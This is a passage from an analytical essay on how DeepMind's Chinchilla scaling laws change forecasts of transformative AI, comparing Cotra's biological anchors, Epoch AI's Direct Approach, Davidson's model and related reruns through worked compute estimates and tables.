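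How much the exponent matters depends on where the extrapolation starts. Raising it from 1 to 1.3 multiplies the data needed for a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters by about 5.5 if the extrapolation starts from the text law at a trillion parameters, and by about 350 if it starts from a game-playing network with a million parameters. A forecaster should therefore start from the text law and account for differences between tasks in H, as Cotra did.

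## Should a more efficient way of training make the forecast date later?

Hoffmann and colleagues found a way to train a better language model with the same amount of computation. In the biological anchors forecast, their discovery moves the predicted date of transformative AI later. Cotra drew this conclusion herself in a 2022 update to her timelines, and several readers thought it had to be a mistake.

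The arithmetic behind the later date is correct. Cotra's size-based forecast gives the year when someone can afford to train a model of a fixed size. A performance-based forecast gives the year when someone can afford to train a model to a fixed level of loss or skill, and more efficient training makes that year earlier. Which forecast to believe depends largely on whether brain size is a good guide to model size.

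### How the date comes out later

Cotra's later date follows from four premises:

1. A transformative model takes about as much computation to run as a brain (give or take her adjustments), which puts N near 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
2. Its developer trains it on the compute-optimal amount of data for that size.
3. It arrives when somebody can afford that training run.
4. The compute-optimal amount of data for that size is larger than she thought in 2020.

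If all four are true, the training run costs between one and two and a half orders of magnitude more than Cotra thought, and the forecast date becomes later. As she wrote, "we need more data than I might have thought."

Her overall forecast still moved earlier, with her median going from about 2050 to about 2040 and her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rising from 15% to 35%. She had come to think that automating most of AI research would be enough to bring about transformative AI, and that a model could do this without learning new skills as efficiently as a person. This made short horizons more plausible. She gave significant weight to the possibility that a language model simply scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second, would be enough. She also found that her 2020 figure for computation per dollar had been nearly ten times too low, and correcting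 it would by itself cancel the effect of a tenfold increase in data.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the Chinchilla paper in his newsletter, agreed with Cotra about how the result affects forecasts. He wrote that someone who extrapolates AI progress should expect transformative AI sooner, unless they had been counting on an even bigger improvement. But in the biological anchors model, changing only the rule for data makes the date later. Shah wondered whether to lower the model size estimate too, but saw no obvious reason why the result would change the reasoning behind that estimate.

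nostalgebraist agreed too, and called this a "weird thing" about the method: it is always waiting for a model that is expensive enough to run, however good the cheaper ones get. That is a little too strong. Cotra has a separate trend for algorithmic progress, which lowers the training requirement every year, so most efficiency gains do bring her date forward. Chinchilla is unusual because it also changes the rule she used to set the requirement in the first place.

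### Can a better recipe cost more?

One reader of Cotra's update objected that people can still use the old way of training, so finding a more efficient one can only make the forecast date earlier.

For a fixed level of performance, there is nearly a proof that a more efficient way of training can't require more compute. The most efficient run is the one that uses the least compute among all combinations of parameters and tokens that reach a target loss. The old recipe's run is one of those combinations, so the most efficient run can't use more compute than the old one.

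The argument counts only computation, but the run that uses less of it usually needs more data, which may be expensive or impossible to get. nostalgebraist made an exception for this case. The argument also assumes that the old recipe works as well as people had believed. *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* (Nardo, 2022) compares the two published formulas and finds that for most combinations of parameters and data, the old one predicts a lower loss than the new one. Someone who had trusted the old formula at large scales would therefore have learned that the old recipe works less well than they thought, as well as that a more efficient one exists. Nardo doesn't take the comparison at face value, because the old formula's loss falls towards zero as models and data grow, and text is never fully predictable.

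The objection fails for a model of fixed size, as the example in the table shows. The table uses the Chinchilla formula with the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues. The old rule comes from Finnveden's replica, which trains a brain-sized model on 15 trillion tokens. This seems close to the median in Cotra's report, which a commenter on the 2022 update quotes as 22 trillion data points. Excess loss is the part of the loss that more parameters or data could remove.

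| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized, old rule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 0.036 |
| Cheapest run with the same loss | 5 × 10¹² | 7.5 × 10¹³ | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 0.036 |
| Brain-sized, new rule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | 6.5 × 10³⁰ | 0.009 |

The same formula cuts the compute needed to reach the target by a factor of 12 if the target is a loss, but raises it by a factor of 240 if the target is a model size. These figures are extrapolated far beyond any model the DeepMind team trained, so only the pattern matters.

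A brain-sized model can still be trained under the old rule with the same compute as before. Chinchilla gives no reason to think that this model would be worse than the formula predicts, and a developer could match its loss with a model one-sixtieth the size. The forecast moves later because the second premise requires compute-optimal training, and a compute-optimal brain-sized model now has a quarter of the old model's excess loss. The forecast therefore requires a much better model than before, although nobody decided that transformative AI needs one.

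Cotra assumed that a brain-sized model would be transformative with enough training, and used the scaling law to decide how much it needed. She didn't claim to know what loss a transformative model needs. If the law was wrong, the model in her 2020 forecast might not have been good enough, and the forecast was too early by its own standards. According to the formula, limited data adds seven times as much to that model's loss as limited size does, so much of its size would be wasted.

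But as one commenter on the forecast pointed out, a scaling law of this kind gives the amount of data that makes the best use of a compute budget, not the amount needed to reach a useful level of performance. Another replied that evolution presumably also optimized its use of resources, so compute-optimal models are the right comparison. That argument works only if evolution faced the same trade-offs between resources as a developer does.

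### How large is the saving at a fixed level of performance?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, overlaid two charts from the Chinchilla paper and extended the lines by eye. He concluded that 10²⁵ FLOP would now achieve what would have taken 10²⁷ with the old way of training. Finnveden had just calculated that the neural network anchors needed 2.5 orders of magnitude more compute, so the anchor-based and performance-based forecasts had moved more than four orders of magnitude apart. Kokotajlo called the choice between them a huge crux. He also thought that, if his reading was right, he should trust the performance-based method less, because it would put transformative AI only about one order of magnitude away, which seemed implausible to him.

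Finnveden doubted this reading for two reasons. First, Kaplan and colleagues had predicted that the 2020 compute-optimal rule would break down, and Finnveden's projections of benchmark scores already allowed for that. Second, the losses in the two papers are hard to compare, because only the Chinchilla formula includes a loss that no model can get below, and the teams measured loss on different text split into different tokens.

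The Chinchilla formula can be used to test the first doubt, and it avoids the second because every loss comes from the same formula. For each budget in the table below, the calculation splits the compute between parameters and tokens by an old rule, works out the resulting loss, and finds the run that reaches the same loss with the least compute.

| Compute under the old rule (FLOP) | Saving over the compute-optimal rule of 2020 | Saving over the overfitting rule of 2020 |
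|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 2.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 10²⁵ | 8 times | 1.2 times |
| 10²⁷ | 39 times | 1.4 times |

The originally published constants give a saving of about 110 times at 10²⁷ FLOP, almost exactly the figure Kokotajlo read from the charts. That saving assumes a developer who trains a model with 110 trillion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, far past the point where the old rule breaks down. A developer who switched to the overfitting rule, as Finnveden had assumed, would already have been fairly close to the optimum. Finnveden's first objection therefore removes nearly all of the saving of two orders of magnitude.

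The compute saving was modest. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the new law cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of leading models. Nardo found that a model with 45 billion parameters could have reached the same loss as PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google trained in 2022, with a quarter of the compute. This probably overstates the saving, because Nardo used the original constants and assumed 585 billion training tokens, while PaLM had 780 billion. With 780 billion tokens and the refitted constants, the saving is a factor of about 1.7.

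Developers also hadn't followed the old rule closely. In Nardo's dataset of 45 language models from 2018 to 2022, parameters grew roughly as compute to the power 0.57, which is closer to the Chinchilla paper's 0.50 than to the 0.73 of Kaplan and colleagues.

Even a real saving brings a forecast forward only if it is larger than the forecaster expected. One participant in nostalgebraist's discussion made this point, and doubted that Chinchilla amounted to several years of unexpected progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, so a two- to fourfold saving equals 8 to 16 months of ordinary progress. At Cotra's slower assumed rate of one halving every two to three years, the same saving equals two to six years of progress.

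### Must the model be as big as a brain?

Shah's question about model size matters a great deal because, under the new rule, compute grows roughly as the square of that size. If the Chinchilla results persuaded someone that the model could be 3.2 times smaller, that would cancel a tenfold increase in compute. A model 18 times smaller would cancel the full increase of 2.5 orders of magnitude, and a factor of 18 is well within Cotra's uncertainty about size.

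A smaller network trained on more data might match a brain, because the trade-off between size and data is different for animals and developers. For a developer, doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the compute. To double its data, an animal has to live and learn for twice as long, or take in twice as much through its senses. Shah finds it plausible that a longer childhood reduces an animal's fitness more than a bigger brain does, because an animal that takes twice as long to grow up is much more likely to die before it reproduces, while a bigger brain mainly needs more food. If so, evolution would have given animals more parameters and less data than a developer would choose. One reader of Shah's newsletter concluded that human brains are undertrained, at least on text, and moved his timelines earlier.

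Shah described this as reversing Cotra's method. Cotra takes the model's size from the brain and gets the scaling law from machine learning experiments, whereas her critics apply that law to the brain and derive the model's size from it.

The main objection is that brains may follow a different scaling law. If they learn more from each data point than artificial networks do, they aren't short of data, and shrinking them would make them perform worse. People choose what to look at next and follow a curriculum that starts with simple things, whereas a language model is trained on web pages in random order. In a comment on Nardo's post, jacob_cannell thinks the Chinchilla results should mainly reduce confidence in how general the scaling laws are. People use far less data than language models, and in 2022 they still did better on most language tasks.

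A second objection is that evolution should count as part of the brain's training. The brain would then have had an enormous amount of data, and evolution would have limited its size rather than its data, which reverses the argument. But the genome can't store the results as trained parameters, because a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses has more than 100,000 synapses per byte of genome. Evolution can pass on a general layout and good rules for learning, but a person has to learn nearly everything else. Cotra's genome anchor, which treats evolution as the training run and the genome as the parameters, accounts for evolution more consistently than an argument about synapses does.

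Nardo shows how much the forecast date depends on the choice of anchor. At 100,000 words a day and two tokens a word, a person takes in at most 3.65 billion tokens in 50 years. (Nardo's footnote gives 5.48 million, an arithmetic slip.) At the same rate, a line of ancestors going back two million years would have taken in 146 trillion. Nardo fits straight lines to the growth of parameters and data in language models, once using the historical trend and once assuming that developers follow the Chinchilla law. The table shows when those lines reach each anchor.

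| Anchor | Historical trend | Chinchilla law |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's parameters (3 × 10¹⁴) | 2030 | 2033 |
| Ancestors' data (1.46 × 10¹⁴ tokens) | 2030 | 2027 |
| One lifetime's data (3.65 × 10⁹ tokens) | already passed | already passed |

The dates mean little because the lines ignore limits on the supply of text, and because Nardo used the faulty third Chinchilla fit, which makes parameters grow too slowly. But the same discovery delays one anchor by about three years and brings another forward by more than two. The lifetime data anchor is plainly wrong, since GPT-3 had been trained on about 80 times that much text by 2020.

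Nardo also gives a less direct reason to expect earlier dates. If the bottleneck is data, the brain proves that a much more efficient learner is possible, so there is room for better algorithms. If the bottleneck were parameters, the brain would prove no such thing, because it has more of them than any model of the time. Commenters replied that knowing an improvement is possible doesn't tell anyone how to make it, and that research fields can stall for decades. One added that a forecaster who learns of a large gain also learns that there is one fewer left to find. These replies seem right, so the argument is at most a weak reason to expect an earlier date.

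### A brain in the Chinchilla formula

The claim that brains are undertrained is easy to test by putting a brain into the Chinchilla formula. Suppose that a brain has 10¹⁴ parameters, one for each synapse, and trains on 10⁹ words, which takes about 27 years at 100,000 words a day. Count each word as one token and use the refitted constants:

1. Limited size adds 482 / (10¹⁴)^0.3478 to the loss, or 0.0065.
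2. Limited data adds 2,085 / (10⁹)^0.3658, or 1.064.
3. With the 1.817 that no model can remove, the loss is about 2.89.
4. The cheapest way to reach a loss of 2.89 is to train 290 million parameters on 7 billion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Training GPT-3 took about 25,000 times that much compute. If the formula applied to brains, and if loss were a fair measure of ability, small language models would have matched people before 2020, and the forecast date would have fallen before Cotra began her work on it.

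The formula also implies that most of the brain's synapses add almost nothing, since removing 99.9% of them would raise the loss only from 2.89 to 2.95. Brain tissue takes a lot of energy to run, so evolution probably wouldn't have kept a thousand times more of it than an animal could use. Brains more likely get some benefit from their size that the formula misses, perhaps the ability to learn quickly from few examples.

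Part of the result is less absurd than it looks. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) describes two experiments that compare people with language models at guessing the next token of ordinary web text. People did consistently worse than GPT-2-large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, so a few hundred million parameters might be roughly right for matching a person's loss on text. But loss on text is a poor measure of what people can do, because GPT-2-large predicts text better than people and can do almost none of their jobs.

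This example also applies the formula far outside the range of the experiments it was fitted to. Given the model sizes and token counts in the DeepMind experiments, no run can have had much less than 0.3 tokens per parameter, while the brain in this example has 0.00001. The five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues left out of their refit also had little data for their size, which suggests that the formula may be especially unreliable when data is scarce.

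It also isn't clear what to count as a brain's data. jacob_cannell estimates that the senses deliver about 10¹⁵ bits over roughly 30 years. At 20 bits to a token, that would be 5 × 10¹³ tokens, or one for every two synapses. With that figure, the formula implies that a model with 12 trillion parameters and 170 trillion tokens could match a brain. Counting sights and sounds as well as words makes the equivalent model 40,000 times bigger.

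So the text law is a poor basis for arguing that a transformative model can be much smaller than a brain. But the same doubt weakens Cotra's argument. If brains don't follow the law, nobody knows whether a brain-sized language model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would be less capable than a brain, about as capable, or far more capable. The increase in her compute requirement is correct for training such a model, but it is much weaker evidence about how much compute a transformative model would need.

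### Counting one discovery twice

A forecaster updating Cotra's model will probably change both the rule for data, which raises the compute requirement, and the rate of algorithmic progress, which lowers it each year. Chinchilla affects both inputs. Under its rule, a model of a fixed size takes more compute to train, but reaching a fixed level of performance takes less, and studies of algorithmic progress measure that reduction.

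Cotra's 2020 model doesn't have this problem, because the model and its data predate Chinchilla. According to Astral Codex Ten, she took her rate of progress mainly from a study of image classifiers between 2012 and 2019, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months. She then lowered the rate, since researchers can't optimise directly for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. The newer estimates, which put the rate higher, came after Chinchilla. Ho and colleagues fitted a trend to 231 language models published from 2012 to 2023, so anyone who uses that trend is already counting some of the Chinchilla saving.

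Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate how much. They use a measure called compute-equivalent gain. If training the new way with compute C / f matches training the old way with compute C, the gain is f. They trained small networks with and without various improvements, then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. They could account for a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012:

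- 352 times from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with Transformers trained by Kaplan and colleagues' rule
- 3.7 times from moving to the Chinchilla balance of parameters and data
- 2.6 times from everything else they counted

On a logarithmic scale, the Chinchilla change is about 16% of the total. The 3.7 is calculated from the formulas, assuming that developers followed one rule exactly and then switched to following the other exactly. Gundlach and colleagues say they don't know which recipe many of the models used, and Nardo's data suggest that the real change was smaller.

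A size-based forecast shouldn't count that 3.7 as algorithmic progress, because a developer gets the saving by training a smaller model on more data, and the forecast rules out a smaller model. To be consistent, the forecaster has to take the Chinchilla gain out of the rate of algorithmic progress before applying that rate to the higher requirement. A performance-based forecast should include the gain in the rate of progress and leave out the larger data requirement for a brain-sized model.

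Double-counting a 3.7-fold gain shifts the forecast date by about half a year at the recent growth rate of effective compute, or by one year at the rate Cotra expected. Extrapolating a trend that includes the gain makes the error larger, because it assumes a one-time gain will continue. If the gain is spread over 11 years of data, extending the trend for another 20 years adds a further factor of 11.

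The gain also depends on scale and on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues find that the two rules give similar results at the budgets Kaplan and colleagues tested and then diverge, although the gain stays below a factor of ten across much of the range developers now use. Progress measured against a model trained by the old rule therefore seems to continue as long as budgets grow, even if nobody has a new idea, but the gain over a model that already has the Chinchilla balance is zero. Ho and colleagues say that their method can't reliably isolate how much any single innovation contributed to the trend they measured. A forecaster deciding how much to remove therefore has to try a range of values, from no gain up to about a factor of four.

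## What do forecasts rebuilt on the new laws say?

The most thorough forecast built on the Chinchilla laws does not use the brain at all. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) of Epoch AI ask how low a language model's loss must fall before an expert can no longer tell its writing from a person's. They then use the scaling law to find how much compute that takes, a method they call the Direct Approach. The forecast is performance-based, so a better way of training brings its date forward.

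Other forecasters converted older benchmark projections to the new laws, reran a successor to Cotra's model, or anchored on the brain's data. Their central dates range from the late 2020s to the 2050s, and the choice of scaling law explains less of that spread than the other inputs do.

### How loss becomes a length of text

Each token gives a reader a little evidence about whether a person or a model wrote the text. If a person would continue a certain sentence with "cat" 3% of the time and a model 1% of the time, seeing "cat" triples the odds that the author is human. A perfect judge, who knew both sets of probabilities exactly, could multiply these ratios token by token until the odds reached, say, 10 to 1. It is easier to add the logarithms of the ratios, and since ln 10 is about 2.3, the judge needs 2.3 units of evidence.

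The loss shows how quickly the evidence builds up. A model's loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Averaged over human text, the loss is the sum of the text's own unpredictability and the average logarithm of the ratio of the human probability to the model's. The second part is the judge's average evidence per token.

Barnett and Besiroglu take the first part to be E, the irreducible loss in the Chinchilla formula, and the second to be the reducible loss, A / N^α + B / D^β. This step would not work with the Kaplan laws, which have no E term.

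A perfect judge therefore needs about 2.3 tokens divided by the reducible loss. If the reducible loss halves, the model can write twice as much before the judge detects it. The method assumes that a human judge needs a fixed multiple of the perfect judge's tokens, called the slowdown factor.

Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, calculates that with the original Chinchilla constants and compute-optimal training, the reducible loss is 1,070 / C^0.154, where C is training compute in FLOP. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so its reducible loss should be about 0.14. A perfect judge would need about 17 tokens to distinguish its text from a human's, and a judge with a slowdown of 10 would need about 170, roughly the length of a paper's abstract.

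### The bound for a scientific paper

Epoch AI considers a model transformative if it can produce scientific papers that experts can't tell from real ones. It puts the average paper at 5,600 tokens, from 8.4 pages of 500 words and three-quarters of a word per token. A poll of its staff gave a median slowdown of 53. With a slowdown of 50, the bound works out as follows:

1. The judge wants odds of 10 to 1, which takes 2.3 units of evidence.
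2. Because of the slowdown, the text has to contain 50 × 2.3 = 115 units before the judge reaches those odds.
3. Over 5,600 tokens, that is 0.021 units per token. A model with a reducible loss below 0.021 will, on average, get through the whole paper.
4. Setting 1,070 / C^0.154 equal to 0.021 gives C = 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

The table repeats this for other slowdowns. The last column uses the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, which give a reducible loss of about 2,700 / C^0.178.

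| Slowdown | Reducible loss needed | Compute, original constants (FLOP) | Compute, refitted constants (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00082 | 5 × 10³⁹ | 4 × 10³⁶ |
| 10 | 0.0041 | 1.5 × 10³⁵ | 5 × 10³² |
| 50 | 0.021 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| 250 | 0.10 | 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁴ |

Barnett's own reading of the method in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023) fits the third column. Barnett's central range of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP corresponds to slowdowns of about 50 to 10, and the "hard upper bound" of 10⁴⁰ FLOP corresponds to a slowdown of about 2.

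The slowdown matters so much because the reducible loss falls very slowly with compute. With the original constants, doubling the length of text or halving the slowdown multiplies the compute required by about 90.

Estimates of the slowdown are rough. Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment in which volunteers uncover a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. Liu thinks this would be hard to score, because nobody can calculate the true probability of a phrase that never appears in the collection of human text. Liu suggests asking people to tell two language models apart instead, because both models' probabilities can be calculated.

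Liu also estimates the slowdown from *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and guessed whether their partner was a bot. They were right 60 to 70% of the time after reading perhaps 30 to 50 tokens, which suggests a slowdown of 5 to 14. That estimate treats every bot as GPT-4, although the game used several models. A reader of Barnett's post estimated a slowdown of 25 to 75 by judging that ChatGPT could write a convincing tweet, and probably a short blog post, but not a research paper. Using a slowdown of 50 instead of 10 changes the compute estimate by a factor of more than 30,000.

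### In what sense is it an upper bound?

The argument assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence". If experts can't tell a model's papers from a scientist's, the model must be able to do whatever good papers require, since experts would notice any weakness. But a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a human. A chess program, for example, can beat every grandmaster while playing moves no grandmaster would choose. A model might therefore transform science with much less compute than perfect imitation requires.

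Developers have already found one way to improve AI that needs less training compute. Astral Codex Ten notes that the length of tasks AI can complete began growing faster around 2024, when models started using extra compute to reason at run time. The Direct Approach considers only training compute and the resulting loss.

Epoch AI turns the bound into a forecast by moving each estimate two-sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ on a logarithmic scale, a fraction chosen by judgement. An estimate of 10³⁵, for example, becomes about 10³².

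But the bound can also be too low, because a less discerning judge lowers it. In the bottom row of the table, the requirement under the refitted constants is 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4 used about three times that much and did not automate science. Fooling a careless reader for the length of a paper is weak evidence of competence, so the bound is convincing only if the judge is fairly discerning.

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, doubts the slowdown model for other reasons. Judges who knew they were updating too slowly could correct for it, and people probably also misread some evidence as pointing the wrong way. Sempere adds that a model might write almost perfectly but still make an occasional glaring error, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures, and that an average over tokens hides such errors.

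A paper's length may also be the wrong target. One reader of Barnett's post pointed out that equations describing nature are short, but finding them requires keeping a lot in mind. Another said that science involves observing the world as well as writing about it. Barnett agreed with the second point and said the method mainly predicts when models will reason reliably over long stretches of text, which might happen some time before they have a large effect on the economy.

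### Dates, and what the refit changes

Epoch AI combined the compute estimates with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms. It put an 80% probability on the relevant text length being between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. The middle of that range on a log scale is about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four average papers. The resulting forecast gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025 and 85% by 2050, with a median date of 2029. Epoch AI describes this as an extrapolation of trends and says it shouldn't be taken as the authors' overall view.

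In *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024), the research group Convergence Analysis tested how much the inputs matter. The version of the model it used had a median of 2033. Narrowing the 80% range for the slowdown from 6.6–433 to 5–100 moved the median to 2039, and narrowing it to 2–5 moved the median to 2076. Making the text ten times longer moved the median to 2057. Changes in the other direction made little difference, because the model already assumes that runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP were not enough.

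Convergence Analysis also replaced the original Chinchilla constants with the refitted ones. It had to do this in Epoch AI's Python notebook, which uses somewhat different inputs from the online forecast and gives later dates. The median compute requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP, and the median date for transformative AI moved from 2054 to 2044. The chance of its arrival by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%, and by 2050 from 43% to 62%.

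The compute requirement falls because the refit raises β, the exponent for data, from 0.28 to 0.37, so adding data reduces the remaining loss faster. The effect is largest for the strictest targets, since they need the longest extrapolation. In the table above, the refit cuts the required compute by a factor of about 17 for the slowest judge and more than 1,000 for the sharpest.

The same change badly weakens Liu's conclusion. With the original constants and a slowdown of 10, Liu calculates that writing a 4,000-word paper takes two billion times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, that much compute would cost 200 years of world GDP. Liu infers that the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person) won't be a scaled-up GPT.

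With the refitted constants, the multiple is only about ten million, and that much compute would cost about one year of world GDP. Both cost estimates also assume that hardware and algorithms do not improve. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, the rate Astral Codex Ten reports, it would grow ten millionfold in seven years and two billionfold in nine.

### Is the irreducible loss the right floor?

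A reader of *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* objected that E is only the loss that one kind of model, trained on one collection of text, would approach with unlimited size and data. A different design would have a different E. E may not equal the true unpredictability of text, and it has even less to do with human skill. The reader added that people predict the next token worse than GPT models do, and asked why a loss close to E should then indicate human-level reasoning.

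Barnett replied that if a family of models is flexible enough, E should equal the entropy, or true unpredictability, of the text, because a language's entropy is defined using a very similar limit. Barnett conceded that the Chinchilla models probably don't meet this condition, since they can take in only a limited stretch of text at once. Barnett also said the method uses people's ability to tell long texts apart, not their ability to predict tokens.

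The reply about human skill is sound, but the reply about entropy leaves a serious practical problem, because the method requires a very precise estimate of E. For a slowdown of 50, the target is a reducible loss of 0.021, but the standard error of the refitted E is 0.03. Restoring the five outlying runs that Besiroglu and colleagues left out raises E from 1.82 to 1.89, an increase of more than three times the target.

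If E is 0.03 above the true entropy of the text, the judge collects at least 0.03 units of evidence per token, however large the model is. A judge with a slowdown of 50 then catches the model after about 3,800 tokens on average. No amount of compute would get this kind of model through a 5,600-token paper, so the method would give no upper bound. Sempere makes a related complaint, calling E a "dangling parameter" because researchers can estimate it only by fitting the formula's other constants.

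Independent measurements of entropy don't help much. Liu converts the original E to 0.54 bits per character, while most other estimates for English are around 0.8. An entropy of 0.8 bits per character corresponds to a loss of about 2.5 per token, but Chinchilla's loss is already below 2. The figures can't describe the same text measured in the same way, and Liu suspects the mismatch comes from differences in how the studies split text into tokens.

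The same reader also questioned using web text to predict skill at science, because loss may fall at a different rate on scientific papers and because an important new paper is by definition unlike the old ones. Barnett had no scaling data for scientific papers and said he would use it if it existed. On novelty, he answered that GPT-3.5 could already write new poems, so language models evidently learn more than how to repeat their training text.

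### Benchmark scores on the new scale

Finnveden's method does not depend on E's connection to human skill. The 2020 projections plotted benchmark scores against a model's loss, fitted S-shaped curves, and used the Kaplan laws to estimate the compute needed for each level of loss. In 2023 Finnveden instead plotted the scores against reducible loss under the Chinchilla formula.

For Google's PaLM, Finnveden put the model's parameter and token counts directly into the Chinchilla formula. Doing the same for the smaller GPT-3 models would have overstated their performance, because OpenAI had trained them on far more text than the Kaplan laws advised, probably without the settings needed to benefit from it. So for each GPT-3 model, Finnveden took the published loss, found the smallest parameter and token counts that would reach it under the Kaplan laws, and put those into the Chinchilla formula.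 The two methods' estimates of equivalent compute differ by a factor of about four for the smallest models and 1.6 for GPT-3 itself.

The conversion made projected progress faster even before Finnveden added new models. The speed-up was probably modest, because the 2020 projections had already dropped the Kaplan compute-optimal rule for large models.

GPT-4's average score on the four benchmarks with published results later matched the projected trend. It did better than projected on grade-school science questions, worse on a reading test and a pronoun test, and about as projected on everyday common sense. Finnveden had expected it to beat the trend, because OpenAI had presumably improved its algorithms too. On the projected curves, average scores would reach about 90% of the maximum with ten times more compute than the leading models of the time, and 95% with a thousand times more. These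 tests were nearly solved, so the projected scores don't give a date for transformative AI.

### Davidson's requirement and its reruns

In 2023, Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up AI research. According to the foundation's summary, the model starts from the compute that would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020. Davidson's central figure was 10³⁶ FLOP. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), both Davidson's model and Epoch AI's later GATE model use the biological anchors method to set this compute requirement.

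It isn't clear whether Davidson raised the anchors to allow for Chinchilla. Davidson's figure of 10³⁶ lies between Cotra's original medians for the medium and long horizons (3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸), but also between the two updated figures for the medium horizon (3 × 10³⁵ and 10³⁷), so it is consistent with either possibility.

Under the definition in Coefficient Giving's summary, the experts of 2020 have two to five years to experiment with the extra compute before they design the training run. DeepMind published the Chinchilla results in 2022, so those experts would probably have found something similar. On that reading, the requirement should already assume compute-optimal training, and counting the Chinchilla gain as later algorithmic progress would count it twice.

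A reader of *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* replaced the 10³⁶ in Davidson's model with Barnett's central range and got dates from 2029 to 2044. Doubling the model's returns to software research, which the reader thought fitted the data better, narrowed the range to 2027–2033.

Davidson's own median was 2043. Astral Codex Ten reported in 2026 that John Crox had rerun the model in 2025 with Epoch AI's newer data and got 2030. It attributed the earlier date to faster growth in effective compute, but in Crox's own breakdown a lower requirement accounts for a large share of the change. The central run originally reached full automation of the economy in 2040. Updating only the growth rates moved that to late 2034, updating only the requirement moved it to 2032, and updating both moved it to late 2028. The average across Crox's scenarios was 2030.

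Crox bases his requirement on existing AI systems rather than on the brain. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and that they had about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective training compute. Davidson had assumed that getting from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more compute. Together, these figures imply that full automation requires about 2 × 10³² FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude below the old figure. The 2.5% is a guess within a range of 1 to 10%, but with this method the rule for training data no longer directly affects the requirement.

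### Anchoring on data

Nardo's 2022 proposal keeps a biological anchor but holds the amount of data fixed, which reverses the effect of Chinchilla. Its figure of 1.46 × 10¹⁴ tokens for human ancestors is correct. A commenter corrected its mistaken figure for one lifetime to 5 billion tokens, but Nardo's stated inputs give 3.65 billion.

Under the old rule, in Finnveden's replica of Cotra's model, the ancestors' data suits a model with about 5 × 10¹⁵ parameters, which takes 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP to train. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same data suits a model with 7.3 trillion parameters, which takes 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The new rule therefore cuts the compute needed to train on this data by a factor of about 700, although it raises the compute needed to train a brain-sized model by a factor of about 420.

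The lifetime figure leads to an implausibly small run of 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. GPT-3 used about 80,000 times that. The ancestral figure is more plausible but somewhat arbitrary, since it includes only words and rests on the assumption that people have talked at a modern rate for two million years. Starting the count 200,000 years ago would cut the data by a factor of 10 and the compute by a factor of 100.

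| Forecast | What it holds fixed | Scaling law | Training compute (FLOP) | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach, online forecast | Length of convincing text | Chinchilla, original constants | 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ (Barnett's range) | 2029 |
| Direct Approach, notebook | Length of convincing text | Chinchilla, original constants | 10³⁶ | 2054 |
| Direct Approach, notebook with refit | Length of convincing text | Chinchilla, refitted constants | 10³⁴ | 2044 |
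| Liu | A convincing 4,000-word paper | Chinchilla, original constants | 4 × 10³⁴ | None |
| Finnveden, 2023 | Benchmark scores | Chinchilla, original constants | 10 to 1,000 times the leading runs of early 2023 | None |
| Davidson | Full automation, from biological anchors | Cotra's rule, with any Chinchilla adjustment unclear | 10³⁶ | 2043 |
| Crox's rerun of Davidson | Full automation, from AI's abilities in 2024 | None used directly | 2 × 10³² | 2028 to 2030 |
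| Nardo | Ancestors' data | Chinchilla | 6 × 10²⁷ | 2027 |

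## What have training runs since 2022 shown about model size and data?

Nobody has trained a model close to the size in Cotra's forecast, 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Since 2022 developers have used most of their extra compute to train on more data, and the largest models with published sizes have two or three trillion parameters, about a hundredth of the forecast size. Models that are probably not much larger can now do software work that takes a skilled person a day. This is evidence against the premise that a transformative model has to be about as large as a brain, although no system is transformative yet.

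### Tokens per parameter since 2020

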